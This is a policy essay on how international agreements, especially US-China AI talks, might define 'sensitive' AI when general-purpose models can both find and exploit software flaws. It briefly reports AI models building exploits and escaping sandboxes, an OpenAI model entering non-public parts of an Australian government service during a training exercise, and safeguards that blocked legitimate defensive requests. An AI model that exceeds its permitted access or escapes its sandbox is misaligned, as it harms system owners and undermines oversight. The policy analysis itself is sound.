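# Defining "sensitive" AI in international agreements when general-purpose models are dual-use

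## How one AI model can be both harmless and dangerous

Governments negotiating an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) have to specify which systems it covers. "Sensitive AI" is a convenient name for the systems they single out for special treatment, which may mean notifying other governments, testing, restricted access or a ban. The phrase has no agreed legal meaning. Drafters can define most weapons by measurable features of the object itself, such as a missile's range or a warship's tonnage. AI is harder to define this way because the most capable systems are general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, including ones their developers did not plan for. The same model can write a school essay, repair software or help somebody attack that software.

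On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The same finding can help an engineer repair the software or an intruder begin to develop an attack.

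Finding a flaw gives an attacker only the beginnings of an attack, because exploiting it is a separate skill. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that after locating a flaw, someone still has to work out the inputs that use it to cause a crash or take control of the machine. Mythos Preview could do this too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers reran the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They had not trained it for this purpose. By their account, the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. A treaty drafter would therefore find no separate dangerous component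 of Mythos Preview to name.

Anthropic limited access to the model to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before others found them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks as a main reason for holding back a general release. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That month the US government issued an order on two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access, which give qualified security professionals its most capable models with fewer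 blocks on what they may ask. Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better still at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

### The model and what surrounds it

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The developer can publish the weights, making the model open-weight, or keep them on its own computers and sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model over the internet. Anthropic's partners have hosted access to Mythos Preview but do not hold its weights.

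Whether a model is hosted or open-weight affects its safeguards, the measures that make a deployed model refuse or block harmful requests. A provider that hosts a model can keep its safeguards in place, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that users of an open-weight model can undo the safeguards added in training by changing the weights. It also notes that the weights fit into fairly small files, which makes it easy to move a stolen model without anyone noticing.

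Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written as a power of ten, such as 10^26. It roughly indicates how capable a model is likely to be, but not how people will use it. A model's abilities can also change after its original training. Developers can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset, and so give a civilian product military capabilities for far less than the original training cost.

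The danger a model poses can vary greatly even when its weights stay the same, partly because it depends on who is using the model. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit when they woke up. The engineers were testing their own company's product, but a thief with the same access could have made the same request of the same model.

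A model's tools also affect how dangerous it is. In the researchers' tests, the model worked in a sealed computing environment with the target program and its source code, where it could run the program, add debugging code and try again. It needed only roughly one paragraph of instructions asking it to find a vulnerability. Without the source code and the means to run experiments, the same model would have had to guess at much of what it could check.

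How dangerous a model is also depends on the target's defences. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the model did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* highlights another result of that evaluation, that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. The same model may therefore be much less of a threat to a well-defended bank than to a neglected hospital network.

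### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Diplomats tend to call such a model "dual-use", a term with two meanings. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment. In the 1990s that office used it to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms control and export control still use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. In debates about technology and society, it commonly means that something has both beneficial and harmful uses, and the harm may not involve the military, as with crime or political manipulation.

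In practice, the two meanings cover different uses. A navy that uses a model to predict when its engines need servicing is a military user, but few governments would call that a harm. In a 2025 case that Boulanin and colleagues recount, civilian criminals did obvious harm by using Anthropic's Claude to select data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threatening notes.

Suppose two delegations agree to restrict "dual-use models of concern" without defining the term. One expects controls on supply to armed forces and their contractors, while the other expects every provider to block help with hacking, whoever asks. Both can sign in good faith and then accuse each other of cheating. A definition based on military users leaves out ransomware gangs (a miss) and includes a navy's engine maintenance (a false alarm). A definition based on harmful uses avoids both errors, but rivals disagree about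 what counts as harm. Repairing the software on a defence ministry's network helps the ministry and hurts a foreign intelligence service that hoped to break in. Anthropic presents Project Glasswing as defensive work, but argues in the same announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A negotiator from a rival state could reasonably see the programme as making an opponent harder to attack.

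A similar confusion already affects how diplomats divide up talks on AI. Boulanin and colleagues observe that the talks on the United Nations' Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were beyond their scope. The main talks on military AI, under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons and at the summits on responsible military use, covered only systems developed for the military. Neither set of talks clearly covered a civilian model turned into a weapon. A draft agreement is safer if it avoids using "dual-use" alone and states whether it means "civilian or military" or "beneficial or harmful".

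Ordinary products can also be both harmless and dangerous. Toyota's pick-ups became the favourite vehicles of the terrorist organisation ISIS, yet nobody proposed a treaty on pick-ups. Boulanin and colleagues raise this comparison and respond that AI lowers the skill a person needs for sophisticated attacks, lets a small group operate at a much larger scale, and may open up new kinds of harm, as in an experiment that used generative AI to design toxic molecules. Their argument is persuasive for hacking, where Anthropic's overnight exploits are a direct example, but weaker for new kinds of harm, where they cite a single experiment. Their drone example is more useful to drafters. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, publicly opposes any combat use of its products, but soldiers in Ukraine have used them on a massive scale. A definition based on purpose, like the one in the chemical weapons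 treaty, should therefore refer to the purpose of whoever holds the item rather than the maker's purpose.

### Why some technologies get treaties and others do not

Nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree in the civilian-or-military sense, yet governments have managed to limit warships, rockets and nuclear programmes. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), offers a theory of why agreement is much easier in some cases than in others. To trust a deal, each party needs to see enough of the other's activity to catch cheating, but that access may also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, which can make the parties unwilling to sign. Two properties of the technology determine how severe this dilemma is.

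Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical features, whether military and civilian versions are developed differently, how armed forces deploy the technology, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version to military use. For example, heavy armour and large guns distinguish a battleship from a freighter. Where distinguishability is low, a state can cheat by passing off military uses as civilian, so the other parties need more monitoring, through better intelligence or inspectors with deeper access.

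Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Integration affects what monitoring reveals about the host country, though not how much monitoring the parties need. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector in a drone factory may learn about the weak points of other military drones, the country's capacity to produce more of them in wartime, and trade secrets.

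To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of all 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Some technologies changed character over time and count as more than one case, which brings the total to 29 cases.

| Type of technology | What monitoring involves | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, narrow use | Little extra monitoring, few secrets exposed | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology before 1970 |
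| Easy to tell apart, widespread use | Inspection would expose a lot, but states need little of it | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart, narrow use | Deep inspection, at a cost states can often accept | 6 | Nuclear technology; early biotechnology |
| Hard to tell apart, widespread use | Deep inspection that exposes too much | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970 |

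Military and civilian long-range rockets are now easy to tell apart, but they were not at first. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had become distinct. Missiles went into hardened underground silos, while space launchers grew larger, kept their liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two powers later agreed limits in the SALT talks. The usual explanation is better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe counter that in a 1971 estimate, US intelligence attributed the clearer distinction to physical differences between the rockets.

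Anti-satellite weapons are hard to ban because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. Spacecraft gained this ability in the 1970s. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans said it would never be used as one but could not find a way to prove it. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the military and the economy relied so heavily on satellites by then that the Reagan administration considered what inspectors would learn an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without an agreement. Hostility alone cannot explain the failure, because in 1987 the same two governments accepted highly intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles.

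Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. The one notable exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which states concluded without a working means of verification. Governments can therefore define a technology in the dead zone and sign an agreement that uses the definition, but they will have trouble verifying compliance. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology decides everything, and their codings are qualitative judgements that another scholar might make differently.

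Drafters of an AI agreement face a problem similar to one the victors of the First World War faced in Germany. The victors sent inspectors into German industry, which had some 7,000 factories, to separate "machinery for general use" from machinery meant for making war material. Many machines could do both jobs, and the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. Because Germany had lost the war, it had to accept repeated surprise visits, which two equal powers negotiating over AI could not force on each other.

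### Where general-purpose models fall

In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at the AI company OpenAI, Hickey applies both measures to foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different applications. The dilemma is that these models will raise both civilian productivity and military strength, so every state wants them throughout its economy but can't be sure what its rivals' models are for. Hickey readily rates integration as high. Distinguishability is low overall but varies across the stages from training to use, and this variation is the most useful part of the paper for anyone writing a definition.

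Early in AI development, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms and low for data, although a small fine-tuning dataset can reveal more about intentions than the vast dataset used for the original training. Compute is rated low to medium. Outsiders may be able to detect large training runs because they draw a great deal of power and give off heat, but the same chips can serve climate modelling and military planning. Once the model is finished, distinguishability falls as the model becomes more general. It rises again only when the model becomes part of a larger system, reaching medium for software and high for hardware, because a missile or a radar has a limited range of jobs.

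Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system. Hickey says that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it would not work well against Russian missiles. Moscow could infer something about American intentions from the system's narrow capabilities. A general model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may also be able to predict the path of a long-range one, which would remove that reassurance. Hickey concludes that limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on models.

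The paper also proposes comparing how much civilian and military capability improve over time. If a civilian improvement of x percent produces a military improvement of y percent, a ratio y/x close to 1 means that the two are hard to tell apart. In 2024 Hickey put the ratio low, since models were too unreliable for most military work, and described them as very limited in their ability to inflict harm. That description is out of date for hacking. Mythos Preview became able to attack software as a by-product of getting better at ordinary programming, which is consistent with a ratio near 1. Other military capabilities may lag well behind, particularly those that need special hardware.

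Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI squarely in the dead zone and reject the popular idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. States let nuclear inspectors in because nuclear plants were separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for use, which could reveal information about everything else the models are connected to. They argue that AI could also move other technologies into the dead zone. For example, an autonomous warship needs no crew quarters and could pass for a cargo vessel.

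The 2023 study's selection rules weaken the evidence here. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and components such as semiconductors. This was reasonable, because states have little to gain from mutual restraint over such things, so the absence of treaties proves little about the technology. But their later chapter describes AI as an enabling technology. None of the 29 cases is therefore a test of AI as such, and the verdict on AI is an extrapolation from the theory. It is best supported for hacking, because the dataset includes cyber weapons, which fall in the dead zone.

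Other researchers mostly agree about the difficulty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates the civilian and military sides of AI as inseparable, and those of nuclear technology as separable to a limited degree. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the problem to measurement, because weapons inspectors can check physical quantities against objective standards, while no comparable method shows in advance that an AI system will do harm. The main dissenter is Baker, whose 2023 work is summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Baker thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods early. This is compatible with Hickey's ratings, in which compute is the most visible input. Monitoring chips would help a government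 learn that a rival is training a large model, but would be much less useful for learning what the model is for.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a way out based on the history of rockets. Missiles became recognisable because governments chose to put them in silos, and governments could likewise choose to make military AI recognisable. Leading states and companies would form "AI cartels" that require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on distinct hardware or stay on isolated networks. This would address only the problem of telling military AI from civilian AI. It would not cover a criminal using a model like Mythos Preview, which is an unmarked civilian product. The proposal also depends on honest labelling, because only systems that their owners declare to be military would carry a watermark. The cartel would need audits to catch undeclared systems, and audits would again expose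 secrets, which is the problem that put AI in the dead zone.

In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe more modestly suggest setting rules for behaviour where possession is too hard to check. Governments would agree to ban certain uses of AI, such as attacks on particular targets, and would watch for the effects. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

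## Deciding what the agreement should do

A rule against an act needs a different definition from a rule against a model, so drafters have to settle what the agreement will require of governments before they can say which systems it covers. The current debate includes five main duties: a government might have to warn its counterpart about a system or an accident, share its testing methods, test models before release, limit who can use them, or ban them. The consequences of a mistake in the definition vary greatly from one duty to the next.

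| Duty | Cost of including a harmless model | Cost of leaving out a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the other government | A message, some officials' time, perhaps a trade secret | The other government gets no warning |
| Share test methods | Very little, because the duty concerns methods and not particular models | Neither side learns to test for that danger |
| Test before release | Delay and expense for the developer | A dangerous model reaches the public untested |
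| Limit access | Legitimate users lose the model, including people defending their own networks | Attackers can use it |
| Ban | Everyone loses the model | The model stays on sale, apparently approved |

Suppose there are 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a rule flags 90% of the dangerous models and mistakenly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The rule catches nine of the 10 dangerous models, but it also flags 19 of the 190 harmless ones. It classifies 90% of all the models correctly, yet about two-thirds of the 28 models it flags are harmless, because harmless models are so much more common.

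If the agreement requires notification, those 19 false alarms produce 19 unnecessary messages. Officials may spend a few hours on each, and the developers keep selling their models. The main harm is that officials may stop reading warnings closely if two in three are false. A ban on the same 28 models would take 19 harmless products off the market, nearly a tenth of everything on offer, and the schools, hospitals and programmers using them would have to stop.

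Drafters can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a broader rule catches all 10 dangerous models but also flags 57 harmless ones. Compared with the original rule, it eliminates the single miss but adds 38 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe if a false alarm only leads to a notification, but much harder if it gets a harmless product banned. A narrower rule might catch six dangerous models and flag only four harmless ones. Compared with the original, it avoids 15 false alarms but adds three misses, which is worthwhile if a miss is less than five times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is also worse under a ban than under notification, because it leaves in use a dangerous model that would have been banned, rather than only preventing a warning. Statistics can't settle how many false alarms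 are as bad as one miss. The delegations have to decide that, and they can't do so until they know which duty the agreement will impose.

Limits on access already sometimes block legitimate uses of AI. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help with the defence. The team fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

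### What the United States and China have said so far

No public text from three years of talks between the United States and China would let an official sort those 200 models. The talks began when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, and the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. The White House said the leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only that they had set up a government dialogue on artificial intelligence. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* compares the two versions and warns that "AI" had no specific meaning in such talks and could refer to self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, face-swapping apps or ChatGPT. The American wording narrowed the subject to "advanced" systems but gave no way to identify one.

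The first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, suffered from this vagueness. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that it focused on military applications. The US sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes the meeting more favourably in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), writing that the two sides discussed the risks of AI technologies, global governance and other matters of mutual concern. Neither account reports an agreed definition.

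In November 2024 Biden and Xi said that people must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement needs no definition of AI because it specifies a decision and who must make it, so it applies equally to a chatbot, a 1980s expert system and any future model. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that it was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. The governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

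The sentence leaves out a good deal. For example, a model that screens early-warning data and reports to a president that missiles are on the way does not make the decision, but it may largely determine it. Sun describes the principle more broadly, as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", which could cover such a model. But Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and proposes examining deployment and decision-making step by step to find the risks.

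Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to open a new dialogue on AI. The White House's official fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It announces a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods", without specifying which goods are sensitive. The public learned about the AI talks from officials' remarks, which MacCarthy and Schonander collect. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol on best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue".

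Bessent did not define "these models". The obvious candidate was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced five weeks earlier. But almost all of China's models are open, so anyone can already get them. Taken literally, the protocol would have stopped Chinese companies from publishing most of the models they make, and Beijing probably did not think it had agreed to discuss that.

At the same summit, both governments also endorsed "strategic stability", but they did not mean the same thing by it. Liu (2026) reaches this finding by closely comparing their statements in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". That description fits a communiqué, which nobody has to apply, but the ambiguity would be much less useful to an official who has to decide quickly whether an event is serious enough to report to the other side.

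A duty of that kind came up on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not elaborate on how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China Daily's report of the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), presented the AI discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

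Within a week the leaders met in Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents" where the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

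Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" and uses it as another name for AI, but in the technical literature it usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could use the technical meaning to argue that an ordinary model was not covered. The Chinese text prevents that argument by using "AI", but that term is broad enough to include a faulty spam filter. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House also did not say what would count as an "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notice each side would give.

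Bessent said in a New York speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover pre-deployment assessment of advanced models, human oversight and rapid warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not list those topics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, with the next exchange due that month, no public document specified who would staff the channel, what qualified as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

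Bessent did say that each government would report incidents involving "its" models. That wording fits the June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training exercise. OpenAI ran the model, so the United States would report the incident, although an intrusion in Australia may not concern China. The wording is harder to apply when criminals in a third country run a Chinese open-weight model that they have altered, because Beijing could reasonably reply that the model was no longer China's.

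Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The most concrete result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent's remark that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

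The two halves of that remark set different limits. "Any military decisions" would include a navy's choice of which engine to service first. "Major military actions" is narrower, but Bessent did not say where "major" begins, so it is unclear whether a cyberattack that shuts down a port for a day would qualify. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons is clearer, because both governments know what a decision to use one is and who makes it.

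### Building a shared vocabulary

Beijing is reluctant to adopt American terms partly because of who chooses them. In the weeks before the September summit, a blog affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV attacked Anthropic and called for a "scientific definition" of model safety in place of one "unilaterally imposed by a single country or company". The quotations come from The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. A blog post is weak evidence of official policy, but the complaint has some basis. Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos, and it chose no Chinese institutions. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

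China has also made unilateral judgements about safety. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that Alibaba prohibited its staff from using Claude after China's national vulnerability database listed what it described as a backdoor in the model. If either government can apply a definition to the other's products alone, the other will see it as a trade weapon. The blog's demand for science does not solve this. Tests can measure how often a model completes an attack, but the delegations still have to decide what rate is too high.

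Experts outside government have already done some of the work on language. Since October 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial expert talks, known as "Track 2" talks, and released three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. The reports give official drafters a vocabulary that people from both countries have already debated, though neither government has to accept it. Agreed terms may also not be enough for a treaty, because two delegations can share a definition of "autonomous" and still disagree about which autonomous systems to restrict.

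Shared terms are probably most urgent for incidents, since a channel for reporting them is the one duty both governments have announced. Sun told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, emergency procedures and a protocol for classifying incidents would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise included a way "to define urgent safety concerns" among its suggested results for the September talks.

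### What the talks are for

Specialists disagree about how much the two governments should attempt, and each proposal needs a different definition of "sensitive" AI. MacCarthy and Schonander ask for the least: a dialogue, with no bargaining, that would be "a regular process of sharing information, ideas, plans, and research" about assessing and reducing risks. They suggest starting with three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. This list is enough of a definition for their proposal, because nobody loses access to a model when two laboratories compare tests. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose idea of "parallel" action MacCarthy and Schonander adopt, described the best near-term outcome as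 "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition.

Parallel action is the easiest plan to carry out because it asks governments to do only what they already want, which is also its weakness. The 2024 nuclear statement, which MacCarthy and Schonander offer as a template, was a promise that each side already wanted to keep. Parallel action can spread a good test to a government that was looking for one, but it gives a government no reason to hold back a profitable model that it would rather release.

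Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, wants a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments would "define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations", biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for at the next stage, and that red lines might follow once the parties have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Xiao suggests a middle option of voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and agreed categories of protected infrastructure, but concedes that Beijing has not yet set out a clear public agenda for the talks.

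Red lines define conduct, so they avoid the problem of sorting general-purpose models. A rule such as "Do not use AI to attack a hospital's network" applies to every model without restricting harmless uses such as writing an essay. But a government's promise not to attack hospitals doesn't cover a company that publishes a model capable of such an attack. To deal with non-state users, the governments Triolo describes would still have to address models or the companies that supply them.

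Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" in exchange for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". MacCarthy and Schonander object that this turns the U.S.-China dialogue into an arms-control negotiation. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also thinks arms control does not suit AI at this stage. He cites different perceptions of risk and a lack of the data such negotiations need.

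Constraints on development, such as a cap on training or a delay before release, need the most exact definition, because the owner of every model near the boundary will argue about it. They also face a political obstacle. McGuire wants Washington to tighten export controls to keep its lead as large as possible, and wants the safety talks to leave those controls alone. Before the September summit, Beijing hoped to use the meeting to reopen the subject of export controls, according to The Next Web. A Chinese negotiator could take McGuire's offer to mean that China should slow down while the United States continues to hold it back. However, constraints on development are the only one of these proposals that would directly restrain a government that wanted to keep building.

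The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, focuses on accidents. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body like the one where American and Chinese officers already discuss safety at sea. Its first function would be the "development of shared definitions and taxonomies", followed by routine information exchange, notification procedures, and joint incident reviews. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular and the scope stays narrow.

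The two countries' record with direct lines gives reason for doubt. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok recall the episode and quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks an AI channel is well within reach but doubts that the two sides would use it effectively. Harjani also notes that the American proposal leaves out private companies, a serious omission because a company will usually learn of an accident first. Godek and Elmgren's plan does include industry representatives in its subgroups.

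Kyle Chan of Brookings said at an event covered by China Daily that the governments could begin with "selective sharing" before agreeing on definitions, discussing incidents of concern on the basis of limited and even public information. Both sides might learn more about what deserves a warning from a few real cases than from a year of drafting. The risk is that each side would choose incidents that embarrass the other.

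Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). They argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect China to cheat, because the Chinese Communist Party, unlike American courts, would not enforce a treaty. They think China wants controls partly because it is behind and would gain from slowing the leader.

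The point about inventory is sound, and it matches Vaynman and Volpe's reasons for putting AI in the dead zone. The claims about China's motives are weaker. Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported by China Daily put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year, so China has less to gain from slowing the leader. The arguments also apply more strongly to some duties than to others. A secret violation of a ban could be disastrous for the country that kept to it, but if China fails to report an accident, the United States is no worse off than it was without a reporting channel, provided nobody in Washington has come to treat silence as evidence that nothing went wrong.

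### Two governments or many

So far this dispute has concerned two countries, and the Trump administration has tried to keep it that way. Shortly before the September summit, it asked the G20 not to write AI rules. China signed the resulting Carolina Principles, which The Next Web describes as a rare case of agreement between the two. A voluntary channel with Beijing is consistent with that position because it creates no rulebook. When the dialogue began, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. Washington is therefore likely to resist a bilateral definition that looks ready for a global regulator to adopt.

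Others want a wider agreement. At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei proposed starting with small commitments that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and adding a global alert system later. Pakistan's foreign minister told the same meeting that governments must not let safety measures turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a thinly veiled criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy.

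The United States and China could agree on terms faster than a hundred governments could, and their agreement would need to cover fewer developers because American and Chinese companies make the most powerful models. But it would not bind the governments of other countries where people download those models and where accidents may happen. Multilateral talks would include those governments, along with many others that see a broad definition of "sensitive" as a way of keeping them poor. If a model is wrongly classified as sensitive, hospitals and software firms in these countries cannot get it, even though their foreign competitors already use it.

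The sentence on nuclear weapons may be the easiest part of the record to extend. In Xiao and colleagues, Sun suggests that China and the United States invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and then take it to the United Nations. Each country could sign without accepting another's definition of AI. Sun would also like to apply the principle to other strategic weapons, but admits that "the definition and scope" would need further discussion, and proposes starting that discussion in unofficial talks.

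## Choosing what to classify: models, systems, developers or activities

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did not need to define AI because it restricts who can decide to use those weapons. An agreement that requires testing, limits access or slows development has to classify something as "sensitive", and drafters have at least seven options: the trained model, its weights, the deployed system, hosted access, the outputs, the developer, and the work of building stronger models. They can choose different options for different duties. For example, a duty to report accidents can apply to the company running a system, while a cap on development has to apply before there is a finished model to classify.

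### Models and systems

"ChatGPT" can mean a product or the model inside it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the weights) and an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them. It defines a system as a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Refusals that a developer trains into the weights are therefore part of the model, while a separate filter that screens requests belongs to the system.

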